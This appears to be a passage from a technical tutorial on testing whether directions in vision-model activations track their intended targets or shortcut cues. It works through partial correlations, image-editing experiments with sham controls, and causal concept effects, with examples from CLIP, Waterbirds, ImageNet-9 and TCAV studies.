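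### A worked example

Suppose that projection and target have a correlation of 0.70, projection and brightness 0.80, and target and brightness 0.75. The partial correlation of projection and target given brightness is

(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.75) / √[(1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.75²)] = 0.10 / 0.397 = 0.25

and that of projection and brightness given the target is

(0.80 − 0.70 × 0.75) / √[(1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.75²)] = 0.275 / 0.472 = 0.58

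Controlling for brightness removes most of the projection's apparent link with the target, while controlling for the target leaves much of its link with brightness. A regression on both is consistent with this. With all variables in standard deviations from their means, the predicted projection is 0.23 times the target plus 0.63 times brightness. For a conflict image one standard deviation above the mean on the target and one below on brightness, the prediction is −0.40, which has the same sign as the brightness value.

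This is good reason to stop calling the direction a target direction until further tests are done. The weight given to the remaining 0.25 should depend partly on sample size. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.50 with 50 images, and from about 0.19 to 0.31 with 1,000.

But even a precise 0.25 may not reflect any information about the target. Mean luminance is only a stand-in for the real cue, which might be something like the weather, which also affects shadows and colour. Suppose the weather has a correlation of 0.93 with mean luminance, 0.86 with the projection and 0.81 with the target, and nothing else connects the three. Multiplying these figures in pairs gives 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the correlations we started with. The direction is then a pure shortcut, and the 0.25 comes entirely from variation in the weather that mean luminance doesn't capture. A small partial correlation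 is therefore weak evidence that a direction tracks its target.

None of these figures shows that brightening an image would raise its projection, or that the model's answer depends on brightness.

### Human and AI-generated paintings in CLIP

Asperti's study applies some of these steps to a real model, CLIP. Asperti first collected human paintings, including works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington, and AI-generated paintings from many different generators. He then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which their CLIP activations varied most. The first two, PC1 and PC2, largely separated the human paintings from the AI-generated ones, even though the method uses no labels.

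What were these directions tracking? Asperti computed a set of simple statistics for each painting and correlated them with both components:

| Statistic | Human average | AI average | Correlation with PC1 | Correlation with PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean luminance | 44.2 | 44.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation of luminance | 17.2 | 22.6 | 0.35 | −0.26 |
| Local contrast | 4.6 | 6.8 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
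| Edge contrast | 7.1 | 10.8 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| Saturation | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.13 | −0.15 |

Brightness hardly differed between the groups and was only weakly related to PC1. The contrast measures were more strongly related to it, but even a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only 13% of the variance. The study's column headings label these values R², but its text calls them correlations, and some are negative.

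Asperti also reports that the statistics were strongly correlated with each other, at 0.86 or higher, and concludes that combining them would add little. These correlations make it hard to tell which statistic PC1 follows. Local contrast and edge contrast, for example, had a correlation of 0.99, so only 2% of the variance in one is independent of the other, and any choice between them would depend on that 2%. It would be more honest to report that PC1 is related to contrast in general.

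The exact figures should be treated with caution. Two statistics whose correlations with PC2 are 0.23 and −0.26 can have a correlation of at most 0.88 with each other, but Asperti gives 0.90 for mean luminance and its standard deviation. The overlap between the contrast measures is plausible because they measure similar things, but the overlap with mean luminance and saturation should be checked on other images.

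Asperti didn't compute partial correlations or repeat the analysis within the human and AI-generated groups, so PC1 might track some other property of AI-generated paintings and correlate with contrast only because contrast also differs between the groups. The groups differ by about one standard deviation in luminance contrast, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 between contrast and the group label if the groups are equally large. If PC1 had a correlation of 0.74 with the label, these two correlations alone would produce a correlation of about 0.35 between PC1 and contrast.

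The separation mostly survived conversion to greyscale, so colour can't be the main cue. It also survived shrinking the paintings to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. It largely disappeared when they were shrunk to 24 × 24.

### Looking beyond the top images

A correlation reduces hundreds of images to one number, so it is important to look at the images too. Researchers often interpret a direction from the images with the highest projections, but this can hide a cue. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O’Mahony, Nikolov and O’Sullivan, 2024) showed this with simple drawings of white shapes on black.

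They trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training images, squares appeared on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. When they ranked images by the network's score for "square", the top six were all large squares, with no apparent preference for the left. Of six random images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left and three were squares, only one of which was on the left. The position cue was thus visible in the middle of the range but not in the top images. Accuracy didn't expose it either, because at this level of bias the network did slightly better on balanced test images than one trained without the bias.

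In the two-number Waterbirds example, images with projections near zero are informative because the contributions of bird and background partly cancel in conflict images. Conflict images make up 5% of the whole dataset but 41% of the images with projections between −1 and 1 on the discriminant direction (before rescaling it to length one). They make up less than 1% of the images with projections above 4.

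O'Mahony and colleagues also used this idea on real photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, only about 1% of the training images show blond men, and a network trained to recognise blond hair can use gender as a shortcut. They kept the images with scores near zero, removed likely labelling errors and sorted the rest into three clusters by their activations. One cluster had hair between blond and brown, and another had poor lighting and other oddities. The third had blond people with short hair or masculine features, which exposed the shortcut. No such cluster emerged when they used the whole dataset.

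They then retrained only the network's last layer on balanced data from the clusters. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA and from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds. Overall accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9% on CelebA and by less than a point on Waterbirds. The gains confirm that the middle images contained many useful conflict cases.

O'Mahony and colleagues tested only class scores and left directions in earlier layers to future work. Extending the test to those directions should be straightforward, because a class score is a projection of the last activation onto a set of weights, plus a constant. A researcher can divide the images into ten equal groups by projection and view a random sample from each. A scatter plot of projection against brightness, with points coloured by target class, is also useful because it shows conflict images, curved relations and outliers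 together.

### Removing the correlation by design

Researchers use partial correlation to try to remove a link between target and statistic after the fact. Those who can make their own images have a stronger remedy because they can build a set in which the statistic doesn't predict the target. Studies of number perception have long used such sets. In ordinary pictures, ten apples cover more area than two, have a longer total outline and usually spread over a wider region. A direction that predicts the number of apples could be tracking any of these.

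No set of images can remove all the cues at once, because the cues are geometrically linked. The total area of *n* equal circles of radius *r* is *n*π*r*², and their total circumference is 2π*nr*. Nine circles with the same total area as one circle have three times its circumference, while nine with the same total circumference have only a ninth of its area. Each set of images therefore removes one cue but introduces another, so a convincing test needs several sets whose remaining cues conflict.

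In *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2026) used six such sets to study ResNet-50. They trained the network to classify ordinary photographs, then gave it images with one to nine items. One set held total area constant and another held total circumference constant. Further sets changed the shapes between images, varied the areas at random and mixed shapes within an image, and the last used pictures from the web. People find two numbers easier to tell apart when their ratio is larger, so Wang and Varma checked whether the network's activations for two images likewise became less similar as the ratio between their item counts grew.

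The effect appeared both with constant total area and with constant total circumference, so neither alone can explain it. The size of each item still might, because it shrinks as the number rises in both sets. The effect also held when shapes and total areas varied between images, which makes item size a less likely explanation, but it was weak in the mixed-shape set and the web pictures. Since Wang and Varma compared whole activations, their result doesn't identify a particular direction for number.

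*Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied similar controls to vision-language models. It generated 10,800 images with 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures, and asked seven models to choose the right number from a list. Three of its six conditions separate number from area and spacing. The percentages are average accuracies for the four stronger and the three weaker models, and guessing would give about 8%.

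| Held constant | Changes with number | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each object | Total area rises | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Total area | Size of each object falls | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Size of each object, extent of the group | Total area and density rise | 77.7% | 20.9% |

A model that judged number by total area should have done much worse when total area was constant. Both groups did better, and the differences were statistically significant. This may be because the objects were larger in images with few of them, and larger objects are presumably easier to see. Fixing how far the objects spread made no significant difference.

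Fu and colleagues' results also show why correcting for multiple tests matters. Replacing plain silhouettes with dots seemed to lower the weaker models' accuracy slightly, with a p-value of 0.037. After correction, the p-value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Their probing results are less convincing than their accuracy results. They fitted linear probes to each layer and found a signal for number early in the vision part of every model. But they fitted them to images of dots that were all the same size, so the total area was exactly proportional to the number of dots. A probe that measured only how much of the white canvas the dots covered could have done just as well. A better test, using images already in the benchmark, would fit the probe where total area rises with number and score it where total area is constant.

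The same design could test a supposed bird direction. A researcher would choose water and land scenes with the same distribution of brightness, or pair every bird with both bright and dark scenes. Brightness would then carry no information about the bird, so the direction's remaining accuracy would have to come from other features.

### Missing statistics, curved relations and reversed causes

A direction that correlates with none of seven statistics could still depend on a cue that none of them measures. In research on X-rays, for example, the obvious proxies for race failed to explain how models could predict a patient's race. Averaging a statistic over the whole image can also discard most of the relevant information. In later experiments, Asperti described each small patch of a painting by the orientations of its edges. These descriptions predicted only about 3% of the variance in PC1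 when averaged over the whole painting, but 30% when the regression kept the patches separate by position.

Correlation can also miss relations that aren't linear. If a projection is high for very dark and very bright images and low in between, its correlation with brightness can be zero. A rank correlation doesn't help, because it only detects a consistent rise or fall. Partial correlations remove only the linear part of the statistic's influence, so what remains can look like a link between the projection and the target.

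Asperti found a large difference of this sort with scattering features, which measure patterns at several scales and how those scales interact. Using 1,009 of these features per painting, linear regression predicted 41% of the variance in PC1 and 49% in PC2, while a small neural network predicted about 60% of the variance in each. When there are only a few statistics, plotting the projection against each one or fitting a flexible curve will catch many such cases.

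However, the most accurate predictors of PC1 did not produce the largest changes in it. Asperti altered paintings to raise the PC1 value that a model predicted from scattering features, then measured the actual change in CLIP. This change was about a quarter of that achieved by optimising the image through CLIP directly. A statistic that predicts a projection well may therefore only be correlated with the property that causes it.

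Sometimes the target itself affects the statistic. Kamitani used CLIP's text activations to predict image statistics from captions alone. The captions predicted 26% of the variance in blue–yellow balance and 13% in texture energy, a measure of fine repeated patterns. Some captions may name colours, but few people describe texture energy, so the content of a scene probably partly determines its statistics, as grass makes a photograph greener. A direction for grass would then correlate with greenness without being a shortcut.

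Adjusting for the statistic can be a mistake in such cases. For example, a camera flash lights near objects more than far ones. Suppose a direction tracks only distance in flash photographs, and the labels record only whether the object is near or far. If the distances follow a bell curve and the labels split them at the midpoint, the label has a correlation of only 0.80 with nearness. If nearness has a correlation of 0.93 with brightness and 0.86 with the projection, then the projection has a correlation of 0.69 with the label and 0.80 with brightness, and the label has a correlation of 0.74 with brightness. These three correlations, and the partial correlations computed from them, are almost the same as in the worked example. The direction looks like a brightness shortcut only because brightness is a finer measure of distance than the labels are. More exact labels would reveal the mistake,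 and so would brightening a photograph without moving the object.

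## How can an image be edited so that only the cue changes?

In flash photographs, near objects are brighter, so a direction that tracks distance will also correlate with brightness. Digitally brightening one of these photographs doesn't change the object's distance. If the photograph's projection onto the direction then rises, the edit must have caused the rise, because nothing else changed. A correlation across many photographs can't support this conclusion, because whatever made some of them brighter (the flash, the weather, the choice of scene) may have affected the projection in another way.

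In the two-number Waterbirds example, the pure bird direction had a correlation of 0.64 with the background, but pasting the same bird onto a lake instead of a forest wouldn't change the projection onto that direction. The same edit would raise the projection onto the direction from linear discriminant analysis by about 6 (before rescaling).

Before crediting a response to the cue, a researcher needs to know that

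1. the edit changed the cue,
2. the target stayed the same, and
3. nothing else changed that affects the projection or the model's answer.

If an edit barely changes the cue, a lack of response is weak evidence that the model ignores it. For instance, brightening an overcast scene adds no shadows, so a direction that tracks the weather might not respond. If the edit damages the target, perhaps by cutting off a gull's bill, a changed answer may be correct. If it adds something new, such as a jagged outline, the model may be responding to that instead. A *sham edit*, which follows the same procedure but leaves the cue unchanged, measures the effect of the editing itself.

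### Cutting and pasting: ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used a sham edit of this kind to measure how much object recognition depends on backgrounds. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. They used a program called GrabCut to outline the object in each photograph so that they could paste it onto other backgrounds. In the test set, they removed by hand any outlines that missed the object or kept much of the old scene.

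The new backgrounds came from other photographs in the set, which contained their own objects. Xiao and colleagues covered these objects with repeated strips of the surrounding scene. They avoided generative filling because a model trained on photographs might fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

In Mixed-Same, each object has a background from another image of its own class, while in Mixed-Rand the background comes from a random class. Both versions have the same pasting artefacts, so Mixed-Same serves as the sham edit. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on only the nine classes. Random guessing would give 11%.

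| Version | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only, object covered | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Both networks lose about 20 points of accuracy between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, but the ImageNet network depends much less than the other on the class of the background. This difference would be hidden without the sham edit, Mixed-Same, where the new background still suits the class. The ImageNet network loses 13.9 points on Mixed-Same and only 6.0 more on Mixed-Rand, while the other network loses 6.4 points and then 14.3.

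Mixed-Same is an imperfect control for the effect of pasting. Another background from the same class may match the object's lighting or scale less well than the original did, so some of the 13.9 points may come from lost context rather than from the pasting.

Across ten networks, the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand was 6 to 14 points when the network was trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points when it was trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the gap was smaller with ImageNet training, since using finer classes or more images barely reduced it.

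Two of their more striking figures lack the sham correction. They report that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. This counts images that a network got right in the original and wrong in Mixed-Rand, but the network would presumably have got some of these wrong in Mixed-Same too. They also found that, for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. This figure is based on the worst of many backgrounds for each object, and an average background does much less harm.

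Covering the object can leave information about it in the image. A network trained only on objects on black backgrounds still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing. Xiao and colleagues suspect that it used the still recognisable size of the covered box.

Their study recorded only the networks' answers. To test a supposed dog direction, a researcher would give the model the same pairs of images and compare their projections onto that direction as well as the model's answers.

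### Automated background swapping

Pasting can also create the conflict images that a dataset lacks. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automated pasting to produce training images. For Waterbirds, they marked the patches that contained the bird in 287 images and trained a network to find the bird in the rest. A generative model filled the hole that each bird left. Their program then resized, shifted and rotated the birds and pasted them onto random backgrounds.

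In their hardest test, they removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training set, so the type of bird always matched the background. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.4% with standard training and about 92% with the swapped images. The marked patches identified which part of the image was the bird, information that such a training set can't provide on its own.

Roder and Schweighofer also tried inaccurate outlines. Accuracy fell only slightly when the outlines were too loose and included some of the old background, but it fell sharply when they were too tight, possibly because tight outlines leave pieces of the bird in the background image. Loose outlines are still a problem for testing a direction, because they move some of the forest to the lake along with the bird. The cue then changes less than the researcher intended, as it did with Pfungst's small blinders.

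The method of filling mattered less. Using the image's average colour instead of the generative model lowered the worst group's score by only about two points. An average colour can't introduce an unwanted insect, so it may be the safer choice for a test. The program ignores perspective and scale, so it puts some birds in implausible places. A sham edit should place its birds the same way.

### Masking and filling

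Masking covers part of the image with a plain colour or noise, so the researcher can measure how the model responds without needing a new background. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) applied random noise to either the object or the background. Models were more sensitive to noise on the object on average, but in some images noise on the background harmed performance far more, even for highly accurate models.

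The filling can affect the model, since few photographs show an object surrounded by flat grey, and trying several fillings is therefore useful. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, on white, and on noise that weakens at higher spatial frequencies, as detail in natural photographs does. A result that holds for all three is unlikely to depend on the filling.

Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026), in *Ill-Posed by Design*, used grey filling to study how twelve vision-language models estimate size. Using 70 photographs of everyday scenes, they asked questions such as how tall a microwave is and compared the answers with 331 tape measurements. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true value.

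They chose size because a single photograph from an unknown camera doesn't determine it. In ordinary recognition, several cues may each be enough to identify the object. A model that uses both a gull's shape and the sea might still identify the gull when the sea is removed, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the sea. When no cue is enough alone, removing one that the model uses should hurt its performance more.

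Meivar and colleagues covered everything in grey except one region:

- **Object only:** the object in the question.
- **Object with ring:** the object and a band of 50 pixels around it.
- **Wrong object:** a different object from the same photograph.
- **Random patch:** a randomly placed rectangle with the same area as the object.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

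| Model | Full photograph | No image | Object only | Object with ring | Random patch | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.7 | 20.8 | 33.0 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 30.4 | 24.8 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 13.7 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.1 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 18.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 16.1 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 17.3 | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

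Showing the wrong object significantly lowered accuracy for eight of the twelve models, so these models were not answering from the question text alone. Six models did significantly better with the object than with the random patch, which controls for how much of the image is visible. Meivar and colleagues call these six the stronger half, but the group includes Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the least accurate of the twelve on full photographs.

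Knowledge of typical sizes helps a lot in this task. ChatGPT 5.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly without any image, while the best of the twelve models reached about 31% with the photograph.

The grey filling itself lowered some models' scores. LLaVA-v1.6 scored 14.0% without an image but 3.3% with the object on grey. Missing context can't explain the drop, because the model had no surrounding scene in either case. Qwen3.5-397B scored 24.8% without an image and 4.8% with a plain grey image. Comparing a masked image with the full photograph therefore combines the effect of removing the scene with the effect of adding grey.

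This complicates the results for the ring, which significantly helped five models. Meivar and colleagues conclude that these models use local context, but the ring also replaces some of the grey. Four of the five had scored lower with the object on grey than with no image, though one only just, and the fifth refuses to answer without an image. Six of the other seven models had scored higher with the object on grey. The ring may therefore have helped the five by making the picture more natural, not by giving clues to scale. The study had no sham ring, and one taken from an unrelated photograph would help to distinguish these explanations.

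In another test, Meivar and colleagues resized the object on its grey background to 1.4 times and 0.6 times its original size. This doesn't change the size of the real object, but a model that judged size directly from the image would give answers 1.4 / 0.6 = 2.33 times as large for the bigger version. No model's answers differed by nearly that much. Enlarging the object left the median answer unchanged for all twelve models. Shrinking it lowered the median answer by 20% for Gemma3-4B and by 17% for LLaVA-OneVision, compared with the 40% expected if a model judged size directly from the image. The median also fell by 20% for LLaVA-v1.6, but Meivar and colleagues class it as unaffected because only 54.2% of its answers fell, just short of the required 55%. A few models may therefore use apparent size to some extent.

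### Brightness and contrast

Changing the brightness of a whole image requires no outline, but it's hard to change brightness alone. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 has a saturation of 20%. Adding 0.2 to each value lowers the saturation to 14%. Multiplying each value by 1.4 keeps it at 20%, but also multiplies the image's contrast by 1.4 and pushes more pixels over the threshold for an edge. With either method, pixels that reach the maximum turn white and lose their detail. A researcher can try both methods, and if the projection rises by a similar amount each time, brightness is a more likely cause than the side effects.

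Brightening only the background may change how a model represents the object, even though the object's pixels stay the same. People see a grey patch as lighter against a dark background. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, looked for a similar effect in models that generate images by removing noise. They compared activations at two regions of the same colour with different surroundings. In three layers chosen in advance, activations differed between the two regions roughly two to four and a half times as much as in matched images without the misleading surroundings.

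Ranka and Chopra also varied the strength of some illusions in ten steps. For one illusion, the effect on activations rose almost steadily with strength (rank correlation 0.976). But untrained networks reached about 0.95, and the effect rose in some and fell in others. A smooth response to a graded edit is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned something about the cue, unless the response also has a consistent sign.

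### Rendered scenes

Rendering avoids cutting and filling. The researcher describes the object, lights and camera to a graphics program and changes one of them at a time, as in the rendered tunnels used to study judgements of distance. Shadows and reflections then change as they would in a real scene, so the image is more consistent, but moving one lamp can change brightness, contrast and edges together.

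The main drawback of rendered images is that models may treat them differently from photographs. Before changing the cue, it makes sense to check that the direction still predicts the target in the rendered scenes. If it doesn't, the test will be weak evidence of how the direction behaves on photographs.

### Generative editing

Generative models can make edits that are difficult to make by hand, such as changing the colour of someone's hair. Many use diffusion, in which a network turns random noise into an image step by step. Researchers often use generative models to make *counterfactuals*, which in this field are images edited to change a classifier's prediction.

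These edits often change more than intended. In the CelebA portraits, blond hair correlates with being female and wearing make-up. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) reports that some fast methods for changing hair colour also change the person's apparent gender, or change so little that the edit is hard to see. If hair colour and apparent gender both change, the researcher can't tell which one made the classifier change its answer.

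Bender and Morik (2026) measured how often an edit changed both the classifier's answer and that of a second classifier, in an earlier version of *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*. For a ResNet-18 trained to recognise blond hair, this rate was 12% for the worst method, 42% for their own and 92% for the best. The remaining edits either failed to change the first classifier's answer or changed only that one. The second classifier is a useful check against meaningless noise, but Bender and Morik trained it to imitate the first, so it may well have inherited the same reliance on gender. Both could then answer "blond" because an edit had made a man look like a woman.

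In their procedure for repairing classifiers, a more suitable judge, called a "teacher", decides whether the edit changed the hair itself. The teacher can be a person. If the edit changed only something else, the image goes into the training set with its original label. The procedure raised the classifier's average accuracy across the groups from 74.3% to 78.3%.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues edit an image by moving its activation along one direction and generating a new image from the result. They count an edit only if it changes the real classifier's answer and demonstrably moves the intended component. For a classifier of freight and passenger cars, 40 such edits came from a direction automatically labelled "tracks". Comparing the images before and after editing showed that the direction stood for a central view down a receding track rather than for rails in general.

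Editing an image by moving it along a direction is a good way to learn what the direction represents, but it can't test whether changing a suspected cue changes the image's projection onto that direction. The projection should change no matter what the direction tracks, because the edit is defined as a step along it. To test the cue, the researcher has to edit the cue itself, for example by replacing a lake with a forest.

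Even an edit that changes only one property can be hard to interpret, because properties that normally go together may then conflict. Darkening a daytime street to look like night leaves the sharp shadows and unlit lamps in place. If the image's projection onto the direction doesn't change, the direction may not encode the time of day, or it may encode it through the shadows. Changing brightness and shadows separately, and then together, would help distinguish these two cases.

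Generators can also lose detail when they encode and reproduce an image, and Bender and Morik suspect that this makes their own edits too smooth. The natural sham edit is to encode and reproduce the image without changing anything in between.

### A checklist

Some edits will fail, so the researcher needs rules for discarding them. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) compared images with matched versions that lacked the cue. They excluded pairs in which the removal failed, substantially changed other content or left obvious artefacts. These are good rules if the researcher applies them before looking at the model's response. Wang and Lu also excluded pairs in which the edit hardly affected the answer. This suited their aim of tracing the cue's effect through the network, but it would make an estimate of how often a model uses the cue too high, because it discards the images where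 the model doesn't.

For the edits that remain:

1. **Confirm that the cue changed.** Measure it in the finished image, at the size the model receives. For a new background, check that people recognise it as water or land.
2. **Have the target judged again, independently.** Ask people who don't know which images are edited to name the bird or estimate the distance. The probe and the model under test can't do this job, and nor can a classifier trained on the same skewed data.
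3. **Recompute the other image statistics.** Compare contrast, saturation, edge density, and the object's area and position before and after the edit. If one of them changed along with the cue, try a second method of editing that leaves it alone.
4. **Include a sham edit.** Apply it to the same images, and compare its effect on the projection and on the model's answer with the effect of the real edit.
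5. **Edit in both directions.** Move birds from forest to lake and from lake to forest. The cue's effect should reverse, while an artefact such as a jagged outline will tend to push the projection the same way both times. If adding water raises the projection by 5 and removing it lowers the projection by 3, the simplest explanation is that the water contributes 4 and the editing adds 1 each time.

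## What follows if the direction and the model's answer move together?

A researcher who replaces the lake behind a gull with a forest can measure how much the projection onto the direction and the model's answer each change between the two images, but neither measurement can substitute for the other.

### Measuring both changes

For each image and its edited twin, the researcher records

Δp = projection of the edited image − projection of the original

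Δr = readout for the edited image − readout for the original

The main results are the averages of Δp and Δr over all pairs, minus the corresponding averages for the sham edit. Each image is its own control, so differences between the original photographs cancel out. If Δr has a standard deviation of 1 across 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its average extends only about 0.2 either side of the estimate.

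Log-odds are a better measure of the change in the model's answer than probabilities. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 98% only to 99.7%, so a confident model seems to barely respond when the change is measured in probabilities.

The correlation between Δp and Δr shows whether the images with the largest shifts in projection also have the largest shifts in readout. It has to be calculated separately for edits that add water and edits that remove it, because both quantities change sign between the two groups, which can produce a high pooled correlation even if they are unrelated within each group. For example, if Δp and Δr average 1.5 and 3.6 when water is added and −1.5 and −3.6 when it is removed, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.0 and no correlation within either group, the pooled correlation is 0.91. Even within one group, a high correlation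 may only mean that some new backgrounds look more like forest than others. A low correlation is weak evidence against a link if all the edits are about equally strong, because there is then little variation to correlate.

Changing the cue in steps gives more information than a single comparison. For example, as forest replaces water, the projection may fall steadily while the readout stays flat and then drops sharply.

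### Four patterns

| Projection | Readout | Simplest interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Moves | The direction encodes the cue, and the answer depends on the cue |
| Moves | Stays | The direction encodes the cue, but this answer doesn't use it |
| Stays | Moves | The cue affects the answer by a route other than this direction |
| Stays | Stays | Neither shows any dependence on the cue |

The first pattern, *co-movement*, is good evidence that the direction responds to the cue and that the cue affects the answer, but it doesn't show whether the cue affects the answer through this direction.

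The measured change in the model's answer is rarely exactly zero, and a small sample can hide a large effect, so the researcher should decide in advance what size of change is negligible and then check that the whole confidence interval falls below it. The choice of images also matters, because the model may not need the background when the bird is in plain view. If only the projection moves, the researcher should repeat the test on images where the bird is hard to recognise.

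If a last-layer direction lies close to a class's weights, it will move with that class's score whatever the edit, so the two moving together means little.

### Changing the target and keeping the cue

The reverse edit swaps the bird and keeps the background the same. Without it, a researcher knows that the direction responds to the background but not whether it also responds to the bird.

Suppose that the readout is the log-odds of "waterbird" and that the two edits have these average effects:

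| Edit | Change in projection | Change in readout |
|---|---|---|
| Water to forest, same bird | −1.5 | −3.6 |
| Landbird to waterbird, same background | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Replacing the water with forest would lower the readout from 2.0 (a probability of 88%) to −1.6 (17%). Swapping the bird would barely change the readout.

These figures separate the effects of the bird and the background, which are hard to tell apart in skewed data. In the simple model of Waterbirds, the projection is α*t* + β*c*, where *t* is the bird and *c* the background, each +1 or −1. Switching the background from water to forest changes the projection by −2β, and switching the bird from landbird to waterbird changes it by 2α, so the figures give β = 0.75 and α = 0.1. For a waterbird on water, the projection is 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85, so the direction appears to represent waterbirds. When the bird and background conflict, as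 with a waterbird in forest, the projection has the wrong sign (0.1 − 0.75 = −0.65). The same calculation for the readout gives coefficients of 1.8 for the background and 0.2 for the bird. Both the direction and the model's answer mostly follow the background, so the direction is mislabeled and the model is faulty.

If the readout depended on the image only through this direction, and did so linearly, the ratio of Δr to Δp would be the same for every edit. The ratio is 2.4 for the background edit and 2.0 for the bird edit, but with changes as small as 0.2 and 0.4, that difference could easily be noise.

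If the bird swap had also moved the projection by 1.5, the direction would be a mixture of bird and background. If it had moved the readout by 4 but the projection by only 0.2, the model would be recognising birds through some other direction.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give a formal definition of the average change in readout. For a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0), and a classifier with output f(I) for image I,

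CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over images, and do(C = 1) means making the concept present while changing nothing else. Without the "do", the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, and those may differ in many other ways. Replacing f with the projection gives the concept's effect on a direction.

TCAV measures how often a small step along a concept vector raises the class score. Goyal and colleagues tested it on pictures of a single bar. The class was the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept was its colour, red or green. Because they could redraw any bar in the other colour, they could calculate the causal effect of colour exactly. In one dataset, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and the causal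 effect was zero, but TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

They then varied the strength of the link:

| Red bars, horizontal / vertical | Causal effect | Difference without the "do" | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class distorted the TCAV score. The comparison is a little unfair, because a neutral TCAV score is about 0.5 rather than zero, and a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. But a score of 0.76 is misleading on either scale for a network that ignores colour.

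The results were similar when they pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. With the object in 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers, the causal effect was 0.13 and the TCAV score was 0.72. With the object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers, the effect rose to 0.69. They had chosen bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse. When the scenes were easier to tell apart, classifiers didn't use the object and the effect was zero, so a strong correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee a shortcut.

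For images they could not redraw, Goyal and colleagues used a generative model to make the edited twins, and proposed two checks on it. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have none. On coloured digits, the first effect was 0.152, against a maximum of about 0.2, and the second was 0.003. Passing both checks doesn't prove that an estimate is right, as they acknowledge, but failing either would be a good reason to distrust it.

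Opposite changes cancel in the causal concept effect. If an edit raises the score in half the images and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, the effect is zero, so researchers should also look at the spread of the individual changes.

### Graded edits

In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and colleagues (2026) extend this idea from one change to a series. They use a text-guided editing model to produce many versions of one image, for example with an animal's fur getting gradually darker. They record the classifier's output for each version, estimate the slope of the output at each step, and average the absolute values of the slopes. With only two versions, the result is |f(I₁) − f(I₀)|, the absolute value of the causal concept effect for a single image.

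More versions help when the response isn't a straight line. Penzel and colleagues compare this to a drug that works at moderate doses but not at very high ones. A trial that compared only no drug and the highest dose would find no effect.

The significance test shuffles the outputs. Suppose five versions, in order of darkness, give outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The average step between neighbours is 0.1, compared with an expected 0.2 in a random order. Of the 120 possible orders, only the rising and falling orders have an average step as small as 0.1, so the p-value is 2/120, or 1.7%. With longer series, the test compares the real order with a random sample of shuffles. It can detect curves and cycles that an ordinary correlation misses. It can also detect a regular zigzag, whose steps are larger than those of most shuffles.

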